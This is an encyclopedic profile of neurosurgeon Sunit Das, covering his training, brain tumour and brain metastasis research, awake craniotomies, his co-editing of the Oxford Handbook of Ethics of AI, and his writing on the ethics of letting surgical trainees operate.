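# Sunit Das: neurosurgeon, brain tumour scientist and co-editor of the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI

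## Who is Sunit Das, and how was he trained?

Sunit Das is a neurosurgeon and brain tumour scientist in Toronto. He operates at St. Michael's Hospital, a teaching hospital in the Unity Health Toronto network, runs a laboratory at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), and is a professor of surgery at the University of Toronto. People who work on the ethics of artificial intelligence mostly know him as a co-editor of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), which he edited with the legal scholars Markus Dubber and Frank Pasquale. It was published three years after he joined the university's Centre for Ethics. His training and nearly all of his posts, though, concern brain tumours.

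That work focuses mainly on two diseases, glioblastoma and brain metastasis. Glioblastoma is the most common and most lethal cancer that starts in the adult brain. Median survival is just over a year, according to *CASCADES, a novel SOX2 super-enhancer-associated long noncoding RNA* (Shahzad, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study from Das's laboratory. A brain metastasis is a brain tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body.

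### Training

Das studied English literature at the University of Michigan and philosophy at Harvard before attending medical school at Northwestern University in Chicago, according to his hospital biography, Unity Health Toronto's *Sunit Das*. It lists his degrees as MD, PhD, MA and BA. The bachelor's is probably from Michigan and the master's from Harvard, though the hospital doesn't specify which university awarded each degree.

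Das received his MD in 2001, according to the dates in his University of Toronto Department of Surgery profile, *Sunit Das*. He then moved to Bethesda, Maryland, for doctoral work in neurobiology at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. He did the two degrees one after the other, though many American physician-scientists do them together in a combined MD/PhD programme. According to *Faculty Focus*, a University of Toronto profile from his first years in Toronto, he was at the NIH's National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke.

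Das worked there under Zu-Hang Sheng, studying the molecular processes that underlie adult neurogenesis, the production of new neurons in a fully developed brain. These neurons come from neural stem cells, which can copy themselves and also produce more specialised cells.

The NIH trains doctoral students but doesn't grant degrees, so a university must have awarded his PhD. The hospital and the University of Toronto don't name that university or give the year of the degree in their biographies of him.

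In 2003 Das returned to Northwestern to train as a neurosurgeon. During his residency he also worked in John Kessler's laboratory, where he moved from studying stem cells in the healthy brain to studying cancer stem cells, which are tumour cells that can renew themselves and regrow the tumour after treatment. According to the cancer stem cell hypothesis, as Shahzad and colleagues describe it, a tumour has a hierarchy much like that of a normal developing tissue, in which stem-like cells produce the more differentiated cells that do most of the multiplying. Das had spent his doctorate on how neural stem cells behave, so he already knew much of the vocabulary and many of the techniques for studying why a brain tumour grows back.

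During his residency, in 2008, Das published a review of cancer stem cells in glioma, the family of tumours that includes glioblastoma, with Kessler and their colleague Srikanth. In 2009 Northwestern Memorial Hospital gave him $100,000 over two years, as principal investigator, to try treating brain tumour stem cells with a self-assembling gel. While still in training, he was also co-principal investigator on a $600,000 award for related work with self-assembling peptides.

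The University of Toronto also lists a basic science research award from the Congress of Neurological Surgeons for 2007–2008, and a residents' prize for teaching medical students that he won every year from 2008 to 2010.

### Surgeon and scientist in Toronto

Das joined St. Michael's and the University of Toronto in October 2010. The two appointments were part of the same move, which explains much of what looks confusing in his list of titles. The university's neurosurgeons work in four teaching hospitals: St. Michael's, SickKids, Sunnybrook and Toronto Western. They see patients at the hospitals, while the university gives them academic rank and sends them students and residents. The University of Toronto's *About the Division of Neurosurgery* lists 32 clinical faculty, 8 research faculty, 36 residents and 32 fellows, and describes the programme as one of the largest neurosurgery programmes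 in the world.

Das treats benign and malignant brain tumours, including tumours of the skull base, the bone on which the brain rests. Some of these operations are awake craniotomies, in which the surgeon opens the skull and works on the brain while the patient is conscious and talking, so that the team can monitor brain activity and preserve function. In *Talking over brain surgery*, an interview for St. Michael's Foundation, the hospital's fundraising arm, Das called the procedure "intimate". He asks patients where they grew up and how they met their spouses, and one patient sang him a Pink Floyd song during the operation.

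In the same interview, he said that with malignant tumours "all I can do is buy my patients some time", and that the hardest part of the job is telling them he can't offer a cure. He said he chose the specialty because the brain, unlike other organs, makes us who we are. The interview was for fundraising, and nobody pressed him on these answers.

One of the two places where Das does research is his laboratory at SickKids, where he is an adjunct scientist in the Arthur and Sonia Labatt Brain Tumour Research Centre. The laboratory studies the molecular and genetic mechanisms that let glioblastoma cells change identity and resist treatment. Glioblastoma mostly affects adults, but the laboratory is probably at a children's hospital partly because of the other researchers there. Peter Dirks's laboratory, in the same centre, donated the human cell lines for the 2024 study by Shahzad and colleagues.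 Das started at SickKids with two small awards from b.r.a.i.n.child in 2011, of $80,000 and $44,100, for work on glioblastoma stem cells.

The other group is based at St. Michael's Li Ka Shing Knowledge Institute. It mainly studies outcomes for patients with brain metastases and how to improve them, using real-world data (records of ordinary care rather than controlled trials) and meta-analysis, which pools the findings of many studies.

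Doctors treat these tumours with surgery, radiation and targeted drugs (Youssef, Sahgal and Das, 2024, *Radioresistance and brain metastases*). Trials offer little guidance on surgery, because fewer than one in eight of the brain metastasis trials registered on the US database ClinicalTrials.gov involved it (Leskinen, Shlobin and colleagues, 2026, *Representation of Surgery in Registered Clinical Trials for Brain Metastases*). A surgeon who wants to know what works for such patients therefore has good reason to look at existing records.

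### University, province and college

Das's home department at the University of Toronto is Surgery. He has a cross-appointment in Laboratory Medicine and Pathobiology, which studies the mechanisms of disease. That department's profile, *Sunit Das*, lists him as a member of its graduate faculty. The neuroscience programme's entry, also titled *Sunit Das*, lists a graduate appointment in the Institute of Medical Science and membership of the Collaborative Program in Neuroscience.

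Graduate appointments like these allow a professor to supervise the master's and doctoral students a laboratory depends on, which matters because a department of surgery mainly trains surgeons. For example, Andrew Youssef, first author on the 2024 review of brain metastases, wrote it from the Institute of Medical Science.

Outside the hospital and the university, Das has served as lead for tumours of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) at Ontario Health (Cancer Care Ontario). Ontario Health coordinates health services across the province and absorbed Cancer Care Ontario, an older cancer agency. Unity Health Toronto lists his title without describing the duties. The role may be to coordinate or advise across the province rather than to work in another clinic, but this is a guess based on the title.

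Das's senior fellowship is at Massey College, a University of Toronto college where graduate and professional students, called Junior Fellows, meet established people from many fields. Massey College's *Our Community* defines Senior Fellows as prominent representatives of academic and professional life, whom the college invites to take part in all its activities. A committee reviews the nominations and the governing board votes on them.

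Das joined Massey College in its 2020–2021 intake of senior members, which the college's principal, Des Rosiers, introduced in *Announcing the 2020-2021 Incoming Senior Members to Massey College*. The group also included judges, a novelist, an astrophysicist and the principal tuba player of the National Ballet of Canada's orchestra. The fellowship is an honour offered by invitation rather than a job.

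### His rank, and the Keenan Chair

Unity Health Toronto and Das's University of Toronto surgery profile list him as an associate professor, but the pathobiology department lists him as a professor.

On 17 April 2024 Carol Swallow, who chaired the Department of Surgery, announced that Das was one of four members of the department promoted to professor, with effect from 1 July 2024. The promotions followed a review by the medical faculty's promotions committee (Swallow, 2024, *Recent academic promotions at the Department of Surgery*). Das is therefore a full professor, and the other biographies are out of date on this point. His Ontario Health post may be out of date too, because the only source for it is one of those biographies. He held the post when the hospital wrote the biography but may not hold it now.

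*Dr. Teodor Grantcharov appointed Keenan Chair in Surgery* (Koehler, 2017) describes the position as a five-year chair, held at St. Michael's and the university, to support a surgeon-scientist at the hospital. Grantcharov, a surgeon who studies surgical education and patient safety, took it up in 2017, so a full term would have run to about 2022.

By June 2024 the title had passed to Das, whom the University of Toronto's *LMP Celebration of Excellence 2024* (2024) listed as "Associate Professor and Keenan Chair in the Department of Surgery". He was still an associate professor then, and was promoted a few weeks later. The hospital's biography doesn't mention the chair, and neither institution's profiles of him give a starting date. If his term is also five years and began after Grantcharov's ended, it would run until 2027 or later, so he probably still holds the chair.

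### Teaching and mentoring

The University of Toronto has given Das at least four awards for teaching or mentoring, which together cover most of the kinds of student a surgeon-scientist meets. Two came from his own division. He won the Ross Fleming Faculty Teaching Award, for teaching undergraduates and junior residents, in 2018, and the Alan R. Hudson Neurosurgery Faculty Teaching Award, for undergraduate and postgraduate teaching, in 2019. The university's *Division of Neurosurgery Awards* lists only one faculty winner a year for each.

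In 2022 Das received the Norman Rosenblum Award for Excellence in Mentorship in the MD/PhD Program. The faculty of medicine created the award in 2018 to honour Rosenblum's years as associate dean for physician-scientist training. It goes to people who show exemplary leadership, mentorship and role modelling for MD/PhD students. Das holds both degrees himself and divides his work between the operating room and the laboratory.

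In June 2024, the pathobiology department also gave Das its Award for Undergraduate Teaching, which requires at least three years of sustained excellence in individual teaching in undergraduate medicine, arts and science or the other health sciences. The university has published the criteria for each award but not the judges' reasons for choosing Das, so the record shows that colleagues rate his teaching highly but gives little detail about how he teaches.

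By 2022 he was also director of equity, diversity and inclusiveness at the Institute of Medical Science, and he chaired the residency competency committee for Toronto's neurosurgical programme. Such committees review residents' progress towards independent practice, so the chair has considerable influence over who is judged ready to operate alone. His own students and residents have gone on to further training and faculty posts at Toronto, McGill, UCLA, Stanford, Harvard and Lund, according to the university's page for the Rosenblum award, also titled *Sunit Das*.

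## What has he contributed to the study and treatment of brain tumours?

In most of his laboratory research, Das tries to explain why glioblastoma comes back. Surgeons can't remove every cancer cell, because the tumour spreads into the healthy brain around it. After the operation patients usually have radiation and temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug that damages DNA. This treatment lengthens life, but the tumour typically returns within six months, according to *Aberrantly activated Cox-2 and Wnt signaling interact to maintain cancer stem cells*, a 2017 study from his laboratory by Wu, Guan and colleagues.

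### Why stem cells would explain it

If the cancer stem cell hypothesis is right, only a tumour's stem-like cells can rebuild the whole tumour, and they survive radiation and chemotherapy better than the other cells. Treatment could then shrink a tumour dramatically and still leave behind most of the cells that can regrow it.

They may resist treatment partly because they divide slowly. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, so treatments that damage DNA do the most harm to cells that divide often. According to *Elevated FOXG1 in glioblastoma stem cells cooperates with Wnt/β-catenin* (2023), a significant fraction of glioblastoma cells divide slowly or not at all, and cells that can start a tumour are especially common among them.

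Researchers test for stem-like cells in two main ways. In a dish, a single stem-like cell should grow into a floating ball of cells, called a sphere, whose cells can form new spheres. In a mouse's brain, stem-like cells should grow into a tumour.

The tests can't easily show whether being a stem cell is permanent. If ordinary tumour cells can become stem-like, killing all the existing stem cells would only delay the tumour's return.

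### The slow-dividing cells

The University of Toronto's pathobiology profile of Das describes a population of slow-dividing stem cells that resist chemotherapy and cause recurrence. It attributes their behaviour to a feedback loop between ZEB1, a protein that switches other genes on or off, and the miR-200 family, short RNA molecules that stop cells from making particular proteins. ZEB1 and miR-200 suppress each other, so the loop works as a switch, with whichever is more active keeping the other suppressed.

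TGF-β would push the switch one way by activating ZEB1, and BMP would push it the other way by activating miR-200. The balance between these two signalling proteins would control when a resting cell starts to divide. The account has changed since about 2013, when the profile's publication list stops.

In *The ZEB1 pathway links glioblastoma initiation, invasion and chemoresistance* (2013), other researchers studied the same loop and found that glioblastoma cells with reduced ZEB1 formed fewer spheres and were worse at starting tumours in mice. But *ZEB1 loss increases glioma stem cell tumorigenicity* reports that stem cells without ZEB1 grew more aggressively and resisted both chemotherapy and radiation. The resistance fits the profile's account, in which low ZEB1 should go with drug resistance, but the faster growth does not, because in that account those cells should be resting.

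Das's laboratory published its own study of the slow-dividing cells six years later. In *BMP signaling mediates glioma stem cell quiescence and confers treatment resistance*, Sachdeva, Wu and colleagues (2019) kept the two opposing signals but not the loop. They attributed the effects of BMP to two other proteins, ID1 and p21, and didn't discuss ZEB1 or miR-200 in their results. Das is the last of the 13 authors, a position that usually goes to the laboratory's head in biomedical papers.

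The team first stained tumour tissue from patients for the marks that BMP and TGF-β signals leave in a cell. Both groups of cells had stem cell markers, but the BMP-marked cells divided at a lower rate. In four tumours, about 10% of them contained a protein typical of dividing cells, compared with 38% of the TGF-β-marked cells.

Next they added BMP4, a member of the BMP family, to three lines of glioma stem cells. Cell division fell by more than half, but the cells could still form spheres. When the team put treated cells into mice, five to a group, the cells still grew into tumours, but more slowly than untreated cells did.

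The researchers also looked for slow-dividing cells in human tumours growing in mice. For seven days they gave the mice a label that cells absorb while copying their DNA and that fades as they keep dividing. Three weeks later, 43% of the cells with ID1, which BMP switches on, still contained the label, compared with 7% of the TGF-β-marked cells.

The figures had been 9% and 55% at the start of the wait. The rise among the ID1 cells is odd because there was no new label for them to absorb. The team suggests that some cells stopped making ID1 during the wait. If so, cells move between the two states, but three mice at each time point is a small sample.

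BMP also protected cells from treatment. When the researchers exposed stem cells to temozolomide and radiation for five days, pretreatment with BMP4 reduced cell death, while pretreatment with TGF-β increased it. In another glioblastoma cell line, blocking p21 removed the protection against temozolomide.

The evidence from patients is the most relevant to recurrence, but also the most limited. Surgeons seldom operate straight after radiation and chemotherapy, so the team had tissue from before and after treatment for only three patients, whose doctors had feared an early relapse. BMP-marked cells were a small minority at diagnosis and a larger share after treatment. In one patient with a further sample from the full recurrence, TGF-β-marked cells were abundant again. This sequence is what one would expect if resting cells survive treatment and then start dividing, but it was seen in only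 one patient.

Sachdeva and colleagues also cast doubt on BMP as a possible treatment. Earlier studies had found that it turns glioma stem cells into something like astrocytes, the brain's ordinary support cells, which would make it attractive as a therapy. Das co-authored a paper with Srikanth and Kessler reporting this change in stem-like cells of a related tumour type. If the 2019 results hold for glioblastoma, BMP could instead put the cells into a resting state in which chemotherapy is less likely to kill them. The two outcomes are still hard to tell apart without better markers, according to *Lrig1 regulates the balance between proliferation and quiescence in glioblastoma stem cells* (2022).

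The study used patients' tissue but didn't test a treatment in patients. The laboratory has since published on other factors that control stem cells, including a long noncoding RNA (an RNA that cells don't translate into protein) in the 2024 CASCADES study by Shahzad and colleagues.

### Indomethacin and COX-2

For the second project, Das's group reviewed large screening experiments on many kinds of stem cell, looking for anything that might keep glioblastoma cells stem-like. They chose to study indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. It blocks the COX enzymes, including COX-2, which cells use to make the signalling molecule prostaglandin E2.

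Wu and colleagues, with Das as the last of ten authors, found COX-2 in stem-like cells from patients' gliomas but not in normal human fetal neural stem cells. They blocked it with indomethacin, with the more selective drug celecoxib, and by silencing the COX-2 gene. Each time, the tumour cells divided less, formed fewer spheres and began to look like more specialised cells. A drug that mimics prostaglandin E2 had the opposite effects.

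The team traced the effect to Wnt, a signalling pathway that helps stem cells renew themselves. Prostaglandin E2 increased Wnt activity, and a drug that blocks Wnt cancelled the increase in sphere formation. Blocking COX-2 also made temozolomide kill more of the cells.

The results in mice were weaker. Indomethacin injected directly into tumours under the skin slowed their growth, but in mice with brain tumours it didn't lengthen survival on its own. Adding it to temozolomide did help, though the authors call the benefit "limited and non-sustained". The older departmental profile correctly states that indomethacin makes temozolomide more effective, but omits how small the gain was.

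The disappointing result may be due to Wnt signalling, which was still active in the tumour cells that survived in the brains of mice given both drugs. Something other than COX-2 was probably keeping it active. The paper's discussion describes Wnt activity as increased, but the comparison, with four mice in each group, found no significant difference from temozolomide alone (p = 0.46).

Other researchers have studied COX-2 inhibitors in glioblastoma patients. *Impact of anesthesia and analgesia techniques on glioblastoma progression* (2020) describes clinical studies that followed encouraging laboratory results. In 2017, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the drugs had shown no significant benefit in patients and proposed combining them with Wnt inhibitors.

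Temozolomide itself may add a further complication. Lombardi, Augello and colleagues (2022) reported in *Up-Regulation of Cyclooxygenase-2 (COX-2) Expression by Temozolomide (TMZ) in Human Glioblastoma* that the drug can raise COX-2 in glioblastoma cell lines. This strengthens the case for giving the two drugs together, but it doesn't solve the problem Das's group encountered in mice.

### The 2009 *JAMA* paper

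A 2009 *JAMA* paper that Das co-wrote linked the loss of one copy of chromosome 10 in glioblastoma to faults in epidermal growth factor signalling, which stimulates cell growth. Das, then a resident, was 11th of 17 authors. Yadav was first and Markus Bredel last, so Das is more accurately described as a contributor to the finding than as its discoverer.

### Counting brain metastases

Das has a more central role in the research on brain metastases. Most cancer registries don't record whether a cancer later spreads to the brain, which makes it hard for a health system to plan care. *Incidence and real-world burden of brain metastases from solid tumors* (Habbous, Forster and colleagues, 2020), with Das as last author, estimates how often cancer spread to the brain among patients in Ontario. The researchers identified everyone in the provincial registry diagnosed between 2010 and 2018 with a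 cancer that began outside the brain and spinal cord, then searched hospital records for radiation to the head or a diagnostic code for brain metastasis.

Of 601,678 cancers, 25,478 (4.2%) had spread to the brain. Lung cancer accounted for 60% of these cases and breast cancer for 11%. Half of the patients died within 3.7 months of the brain diagnosis. The researchers put the yearly rate of cancer spreading to the brain at 24.2 per 100,000 people, higher than the rate for all cancers that start in the brain combined.

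This rate is high compared with other estimates. Liu, Walker and colleagues (2022) report in *Brain Metastases among Cancer Patients Diagnosed from 2010–2017 in Canada* that population studies elsewhere found rates of 7 to 14 per 100,000. *Incidence of intra-axial brain metastases in Eastern Finland* gives a rate of 10.2 for one Finnish region, counting only metastases confirmed by MRI.

Some of the gap probably comes from the definition. The Ontario code also covers metastases in the membranes around the brain. Habbous and colleagues may also have counted some patients who had no brain metastases, because radiation to the head can be preventive, particularly in small-cell lung cancer. Their definition excludes preventive radiation for one type of leukaemia but not for lung cancer.

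Das co-authored two later Ontario studies of breast cancer. He is fifth of 11 authors on *Analysis of Rates of Brain Metastases and Association With Breast Cancer Subtypes* (Wang, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) and seventh of 11 on *Incidence of treated brain metastases among patients with stage I-III breast cancer* (Jerzak, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026).

### Do targeted drugs help?

Das and Anders Erickson, a student at the university's Institute of Medical Science, pooled published studies of targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules in a cancer. Several of the analyses concern HER2, a growth receptor that some breast cancers overproduce.

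*HER2-targeted therapy prolongs survival in patients with HER2-positive breast cancer* (Erickson, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2020) covers 97 studies of 7,157 patients with brain metastases. In the 21 studies that allowed a comparison of survival, patients on HER2-targeted drugs died at about half the rate of those on other treatment (hazard ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.56). Brain tumours shrank substantially in 19% of patients but almost never disappeared.

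The survival figure probably overstates the drugs' benefit. Only four of the 97 studies were randomised trials, and 59 used existing records. In those 59, doctors may have given the drugs to patients who were already likely to live longer. The authors rated 39 studies as at high risk of bias.

In a smaller analysis, *Assessment of Effectiveness and Safety of Osimertinib*, Erickson, Brastianos and Das (2020) pooled 15 studies with 324 patients. Osimertinib is a drug for lung cancers with changes in another growth receptor, EGFR. They found that serious side effects were no more common than with other targeted drugs, and in some comparisons less common.

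In *The Impact of Targeted Therapy on Intracranial Metastatic Disease Incidence and Survival*, Erickson and Das (2019) describe a possible paradox of targeted drugs. By controlling cancer in the rest of the body, the drugs keep patients alive longer, which could give hidden cancer cells in the brain time to grow.

*Dual- versus single-agent HER2 inhibition and incidence of intracranial metastatic disease* (Erickson, Habbous and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea using data from 19 randomised trials involving 32,572 patients. Four of the trials compared two HER2 drugs with one, the antibody trastuzumab. Patients on two drugs lived longer, but 3.1% developed brain metastases, compared with 3.0% of those on trastuzumab alone.

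This is much stronger evidence than the survival analysis because patients were randomly assigned to treatments, but it doesn't rule out the hypothesis. In advanced cancer, patients on trastuzumab alone had a 53% higher risk of brain metastases than patients on chemotherapy or a different HER2 drug. Only two studies reported regular brain scans, so the others could easily have missed metastases that caused no symptoms.

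### Predicting who will develop them

Doctors rarely scan a cancer patient's brain before symptoms appear, and scanning everyone would cost too much. Das and his student Marco Istasy therefore tried to use machine learning to predict which patients most need scans. They described early results from more than 50,000 breast cancer patients in *Predicting Intracranial Metastatic Disease in Breast Cancer Patients Using Machine-Learning*, published in AANS Neurosurgeon. The model flagged 68% of the patients who developed brain metastases, and 93% of those it flagged did develop them.

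In *Machine learning identifies prognosticators of intracranial metastatic disease*, Istasy, Verma and colleagues (2026) used Ontario records for 86,082 patients with breast cancer and 57,259 with lung cancer to build models that predict brain metastases from details such as stage, tumour size and cancer subtype. They trained the models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models accounted for patients who died before any brain metastasis could appear.

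The main measure of accuracy is how often a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients develops a metastasis sooner. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The models scored 0.95 for breast cancer and 0.88 for lung cancer, while a conventional statistical model with the same variables scored 0.83 and 0.75. The improvement is surprisingly large, which is a good reason to repeat the test outside Ontario.

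Ranking patients well is easier than identifying the few who will soon develop a brain metastasis. Only 0.6% of the breast cancer patients developed one within a year. On a measure of the average proportion of flagged patients who develop one, the model scored 0.17 at one year and 0.63 at five years. Guessing would score about 0.006 at one year, so the model did far better than chance, but most of its one-year alarms would still be false.

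The early figures looked better partly because about 15% of patients in that dataset had brain metastases, compared with 3.1% of the breast cancer patients in the full study. When a disease is rarer, a larger share of positive results are false alarms.

The models could still narrow down whom to scan. They classed about 6% of the breast cancer patients in the test group as high risk, meaning a predicted chance above 10% over five years. They also classed about a third of the lung cancer patients as high risk, which would still mean many scans.

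Istasy and colleagues name several weaknesses in their study. They had no data on the EGFR, ALK and ROS1 mutations that affect the spread of lung cancer, and they grouped small-cell lung cancer with other types. They also split the patients at random rather than by date, so they can't tell how well a model trained on patients from earlier years would work now that treatment has changed. And because doctors ordered most of the recorded scans after symptoms appeared, the models may be poor at predicting metastases without symptoms, which screening is meant to catch. Nobody has yet shown that using the models helps patients live longer.

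### Operating on patients who are awake

When he operates, Das tries to remove as much of a brain tumour as possible without impairing the patient's speech or movement. The areas that control them vary from person to person, and a tumour can push them out of place. In an awake craniotomy, the surgeon can check for these areas by asking the patient to talk or move. Typically, the surgeon applies a weak electric current to a small patch of brain and leaves that patch alone if the patient's speech falters. The team also talks with the patient throughout the operation so that it can notice problems as they arise.

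The patient can bear this because the brain has no pain receptors. The anaesthetist numbs the scalp, which does have them, and gives a sedative that leaves the patient able to respond. Das was sixth of seven authors on a 2013 paper about using a scalp block and the sedative dexmedetomidine for high-risk patients and long operations.

In his interview with St. Michael's Foundation, Das recalled an older man who talked during surgery about serving with the Royal Canadian Air Force in wartime Europe. Stories like this keep a patient talking, but Das also values them for their own sake. He called his connection with patients the best part of his job.

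Das estimates that about half of Canadians with a new brain tumour have a malignant one. He tells these patients that the team will do everything it can and that "I'll be with them through the whole of it", but he doesn't promise a cure.

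## How did a neurosurgeon come to edit a handbook on the ethics of AI?

Das came to the Handbook through the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, an interdisciplinary centre he joined in 2017. That year its director, the law professor Markus Dubber, was starting Ethics of AI in Context, a programme of talks and research. Das gave one of its early seminars in October, and the idea for the book arose before the end of the year.

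He kept his surgical and laboratory posts. According to Unity Health Toronto, his work at the Centre covers AI in medicine, professional identity in medical practice and the ethics of surgical innovation. He had studied philosophy before medicine, so he was partly returning to an old subject.

Dubber's programme grew quickly. Sorensen (2018), writing for the university, reports that one talk in the autumn of 2017 drew about twice the Centre's usual audience and led to a full series. A year later the Centre had added three research fellowships and a graduate course. Sorensen calls the programme "very much Dubber's brainchild". Dubber told him that the Centre aimed to bring doctors and engineers together with historians and philosophers to help people understand the ethical questions about AI, not to answer them.

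The Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI Lab Affiliates*, a list from about 2021, has 13 faculty members. Das is the only one from medicine, and the others come from law, philosophy, computer science, English, economics and other fields.

### The 2017 seminar

Das's seminar, "AI in Medicine: Hopes? Nightmares?", took place on 17 October 2017. The University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics advertised it in *AI in Medicine* (2017), suggesting that AI might help doctors spot the early signs of a stroke on a scan or choose a cancer patient's next chemotherapy drug. The Centre added that questions about transparency, judgment and responsibility go to the core of the "compact that grounds the place of medicine" in society.

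The announcement didn't define that compact, but what the Centre meant is clear enough. People let a surgeon open their skulls because they expect the surgeon to explain the advice, consider their particular case and answer for the result. Software that recommends a drug without showing how it reached the recommendation makes each of these harder.

In the talk, Das discussed ethical problems that had come up when people applied AI to law, and how the same problems could arise in medicine. The comparison is sensible, since judges and doctors both make decisions that can change a stranger's life, and both have to justify them. But it is limited, because a court usually gives its reasons in public and the losing side can often appeal, while a patient who distrusts a recommendation can refuse the treatment.

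Sorensen doesn't say which talk drew the large audience. It probably wasn't Das's, because the Centre listed his talk seventh among its AI items for 2017. He spoke there about AI again in 2019, on the limits of certainty in diagnosis, and contributed to the Centre's series on the ethics of COVID-19 in 2020.

### From idea to book

In their *Editors' Preface*, Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2019) date the idea for the book to late 2017. Its working title was *Handbook of Ethics of AI in Context*, after the Centre's programme. They had dropped "in Context" by the summer of 2018, when they invited contributors, but say the approach stayed the same.

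The Ethics of AI Lab at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics held a workshop for the project in March 2019, according to the Centre. The editors signed their preface that August, expecting the book to come out the following spring. Oxford University Press published it in July 2020, and a paperback followed in 2021.

Some of the contributors already had ties to the Centre. The philosopher Mark Kingwell, who wrote on whether sentient AIs would be persons, and Avery Slater, who wrote on AI and the humanities, were affiliates of the lab. Petra Molnar, who wrote on migration, had spoken at the Centre in October 2018 about the Canadian government's use of AI in immigration and refugee cases. Dubber arranged that event at short notice, a week after a report on the subject came out.

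Students helped too, compiling an online annotated bibliography for the book that had more than 800 sources at the launch, as Zulak (2020) reports in *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook'*. It now has more than 900 sources.

### What the editors meant by context

The words "in Context" disappeared from the title, but Dubber and colleagues still call the book's approach contextual, in four senses:

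- It treats ethics alongside other ways of deciding what people ought to do, such as law, regulation, philosophy and policy.
- It treats AI alongside related technologies, for which they give machine learning, big data and robotics as examples.
- It draws on the social sciences, the humanities and professions such as law, medicine and engineering, as well as on computer science.
- It covers everyone involved in AI, from engineers and venture capitalists to government officials and the general public.

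The editors kept their definitions loose on purpose, because they wanted room for chapters on the limits of particular algorithms and on whether an AI could be conscious and have rights. They list machine learning as a neighbour of AI, which is odd because most researchers class it as a branch of AI. They also wanted contributors to break new ground, and saw the book more as a way to shape a young field than to review its literature.

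The book has 896 pages and 44 chapters, divided into five parts of very unequal size. The chapter counts below come from the table of contents reproduced on the website Explore AI Ethics.

| Part | Chapters | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction & Overview | 3 | What AI is, and how its ethics relates to fields such as data ethics and robot ethics |
| II. Frameworks & Modes | 4 | How ethics differs from law and policy, and who should write and apply the rules |
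| III. Concepts & Issues | 14 | Bias, transparency, responsibility, work, consent and the moral status of machines |
| IV. Perspectives & Approaches | 13 | Views from particular disciplines and from particular parts of the world |
| V. Cases & Applications | 10 | Medicine, law, transport, the military, migration, education, work and cities |

In the second part, Dubber and colleagues ask what role professions should play in regulating themselves, given that they claim to define and enforce good judgment among their own members. That question matters to any surgeon. Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt wrote a chapter on professional norms in AI. In another chapter, Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna called for an end to "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to make a company look responsible without changing much.

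### How much of the editing did Das do?

It's hard to tell. Das didn't write any of the 44 chapters. Alessandro Blasimme and Effy Vayena wrote the one on medicine, which covers biomedical research, patient care and public health, and Cody Turner and Susan Schneider wrote the one closest to neurosurgery, on radical brain enhancement. But the other editors, Dubber and Pasquale, didn't write chapters either, so this isn't a sign that Das did less than they did.

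Das's only signed contribution to the handbook is the preface, which all three editors signed without saying who drafted what. It's therefore fair to cite as a view he shares, but not as his own argument. The chapters are weaker evidence of his views, because an editor can accept a chapter he disagrees with. The papers Das wrote himself are a better guide to what he thinks about AI in medicine.

Dubber probably led the project. He directed the Centre, had already co-edited several Oxford handbooks and was editor-in-chief of the law section of Oxford Handbooks Online, according to Kisch Online's bookseller page for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He also spoke for the book at its launch. He told Zulak that he liked the format because it let him include scholars nobody had thought of as central to a field. That would also be a reason to choose a neurosurgeon as co-editor, particularly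 as the other two editors were law professors. Das may have advised mainly on medicine, but that's a guess from his background.

### Reception

Fabio Tollon, a philosopher at Bielefeld University, reviewed the Handbook in *Prometheus*, a journal of innovation studies. He credited the "acumen of its editors" and predicted that the book "will remain relevant despite these shifting conceptual and methodological sands". The bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes him on its page for the book. Booksellers tend to choose favourable quotations, so these show his admiration for the editing but may leave out any criticisms he had.

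Explore AI Ethics is less enthusiastic, and suggests that the handbook's variety of topics illustrates the "at times exasperating vagueness" of the field's boundaries. This is a fair worry about a book that covers sexuality, smart cities and military AI, but the editors chose that breadth deliberately.

Tollon's prediction has held up better for some chapters than for others. The book came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and none of its chapter titles mentions chatbots or language models, so readers interested in those will need something newer. The chapters on accountability, consent and professional norms are probably less dated, because people were arguing about these issues long before AI.

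### Letting trainees operate

At the Centre, Das also published his own arguments about surgical ethics. In *Imperfect by design*, Brenna and Das (2021) ask how a profession that promises each patient the best possible care can justify the fact that every surgeon must do each operation for the first time on somebody. Das conceived the study and revised the drafts written by Connor Brenna of the university's medical school.

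Brenna and Das start from the fact that, in a teaching hospital, the trainee holding the instrument is often not the best person in the room for the job. A staff surgeon who hands over part of an operation is therefore choosing "suboptimal care for the patient being operated on", as they put it in *Justifying the Consequences of Trainee Medicine*, a blog post about the paper.

This conflicts with how doctors usually describe their duties. Medical ethics is largely deontological, meaning that it judges doctors' actions by their duties, mainly the duty to the individual patient. A health system has to be more utilitarian and consider the total benefit to everyone it serves, because its resources are limited and its surgeons eventually retire. If the best surgeon always operated, patients would get better care for a few decades but then have no one to operate on them.

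Brenna and Das argue that doctors have a social contract with the public as well as with each patient, and that keeping society supplied with skilled surgeons fits that contract better than giving every patient unreserved priority. But they say individual doctors should still put the patient in front of them first as far as the system allows.

In the blog post, Brenna and Das describe doctors as "regularly teleologically suspending" their commitment to the patient. The phrase echoes the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who asked whether Abraham could set ethics aside for a higher purpose when God told him to sacrifice Isaac. The comparison is out of proportion to letting a resident close a wound, but it makes clear that they think the patient really loses something.

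It is less clear how much the patient loses. Brenna and Das point out that teaching hospitals are associated with better care than other hospitals, which suggests that supervision and other safeguards make up for much of the trainees' inexperience. So a patient could get worse care than the staff surgeon alone would have given and still do better than at a hospital without trainees.

The argument also depends on the burden being shared fairly. Today's patients benefit from surgeons who learned on earlier patients, so it seems reasonable to ask them to help train the surgeons who will treat later ones. It would be less reasonable if hospitals mostly gave trainees the patients least likely to object.

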